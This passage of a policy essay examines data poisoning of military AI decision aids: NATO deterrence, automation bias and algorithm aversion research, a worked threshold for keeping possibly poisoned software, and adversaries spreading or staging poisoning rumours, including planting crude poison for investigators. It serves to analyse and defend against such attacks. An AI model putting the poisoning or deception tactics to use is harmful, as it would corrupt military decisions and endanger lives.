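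Kunertova wants clearer thresholds too, but would combine them with what she calls deterrence by ambiguity, in which NATO would look resilient while hiding how its most sensitive AI works. The two aims may conflict after a dangerous failure. To convince an adversary that the failure was an accident, NATO would have to show some evidence, and the best evidence might be the design it was trying to hide.

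A red line against poisoning would also be weak because neither side could verify that the other was observing it. An agreement limited to nuclear warning systems might still be worth having, because each side would have a strong interest in keeping it. A government that corrupts its rival's warning system could itself be attacked in response to a false warning.

### Trusting a bad system and abandoning a good one

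Commanders who can't tell whether a model is sound may act on the output of a corrupted one, or they may slow down, overrule or switch off a sound one because they suspect it. Hershkovitz treats both mistakes as aims for an adversary.

Psychologists have produced both mistakes in experiments without any poisoning. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny is called automation bias.

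Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found the reverse in *Algorithm Aversion*. Across five studies, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than a human. They had also seen it make mistakes, which they forgave less readily than a person's.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied the two effects together in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave some of them advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers did not assign people their level of knowledge, so other differences between the groups could explain part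 of the result. The participants were also members of the public, and trained officers may behave differently. Still, the result suggests a risk in Kunertova's recommendation that NATO teach its commanders about AI, because a short course might leave them with the level of knowledge at which people are most inclined to trust it too much.

Chernavskikh and Palayer add that an officer under time pressure may be unable to check a system's answer properly even if he understands how the system works. They also think that fluent language makes users overestimate a system, and that the layout or wording of an answer can influence a leader's choice even when it contains no recommendation. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the American policy institute IAPS, concludes that poisoned data can affect a decision to use force even where a human formally remains in control.

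The right response to suspicion depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that sound software finds 95 of 100 launchers, staff working without it find 60, and a poisoned version finds 20. Using sound software gains G = 35 launchers compared with working by hand, and using the poisoned version loses H = 40. Commanders do better to keep the software as long as the probability that it is poisoned is below

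G / (G + H) = 35 / 75 ≈ 47%

With a 10% chance of poisoning, the expected number of launchers found is 87.5 with the software and 60 without it, so switching it off as a precaution would mean finding 27.5 fewer on average. A system that could contribute to a mistaken nuclear launch calls for more caution. If the loss from a false alarm is 1,000 times the gain from faster warning, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and even a faint suspicion of poisoning is a good reason not to act on the system's warning alone.

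### Suspicion as a weapon

An adversary may therefore benefit from persuading an army that its software is poisoned, whether or not it is. Hershkovitz argues that when analysts and commanders lose confidence in this way, the adversary gains the initiative. Conti lists hesitation and a return to slower human decisions among the benefits of his policy. RAND says the "(perceived) vulnerability" of AI systems weakens the credibility of British defence with both allies and adversaries.

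In the launcher example, an army that believes a false rumour and switches off sound software finds 60 launchers instead of 95, a loss of 35. If the rumour has a one-in-four chance of being believed, the average loss is about 9 launchers. Real poisoning would cause a loss of 75 if it succeeded, but with a one-in-ten chance of success, the average loss would be 7.5. On these invented figures, the rumour does slightly more damage, and spreading it requires no agent and no access to the data.

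An adversary could support the rumour by planting crude poison for investigators to find, so that they would doubt everything else from the same supplier. After a public claim of sabotage, staff might also read every ordinary software fault as confirmation, and the frequent false alarms from backdoor scanners would add to their worry. In 2020 RAND advised strategists to consider the perceived potential of AI capabilities "whether they exist or not".

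The tactic could also backfire. A warning, even a false one, may prompt the army to check its data, buy a second model and rehearse working by hand, which would make a later attack less effective. A state that had planted a flaw would therefore have good reason to keep quiet. Repeated claims that led to nothing would also become less credible, and staff might eventually ignore a true one.

No study has measured how a headquarters behaves when told that its software may be poisoned, though an exercise could do so fairly easily. Organisers could give several staffs the same software, tell some that it might have been tampered with, corrupt it for half of the warned staffs and half of the others, and compare their decisions. Kunertova recommends exercises with manipulated inputs so that troops learn to question AI output without losing speed. If these exercises also included staffs falsely warned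 about sound software, they would show how much speed and accuracy an army loses to suspicion alone.
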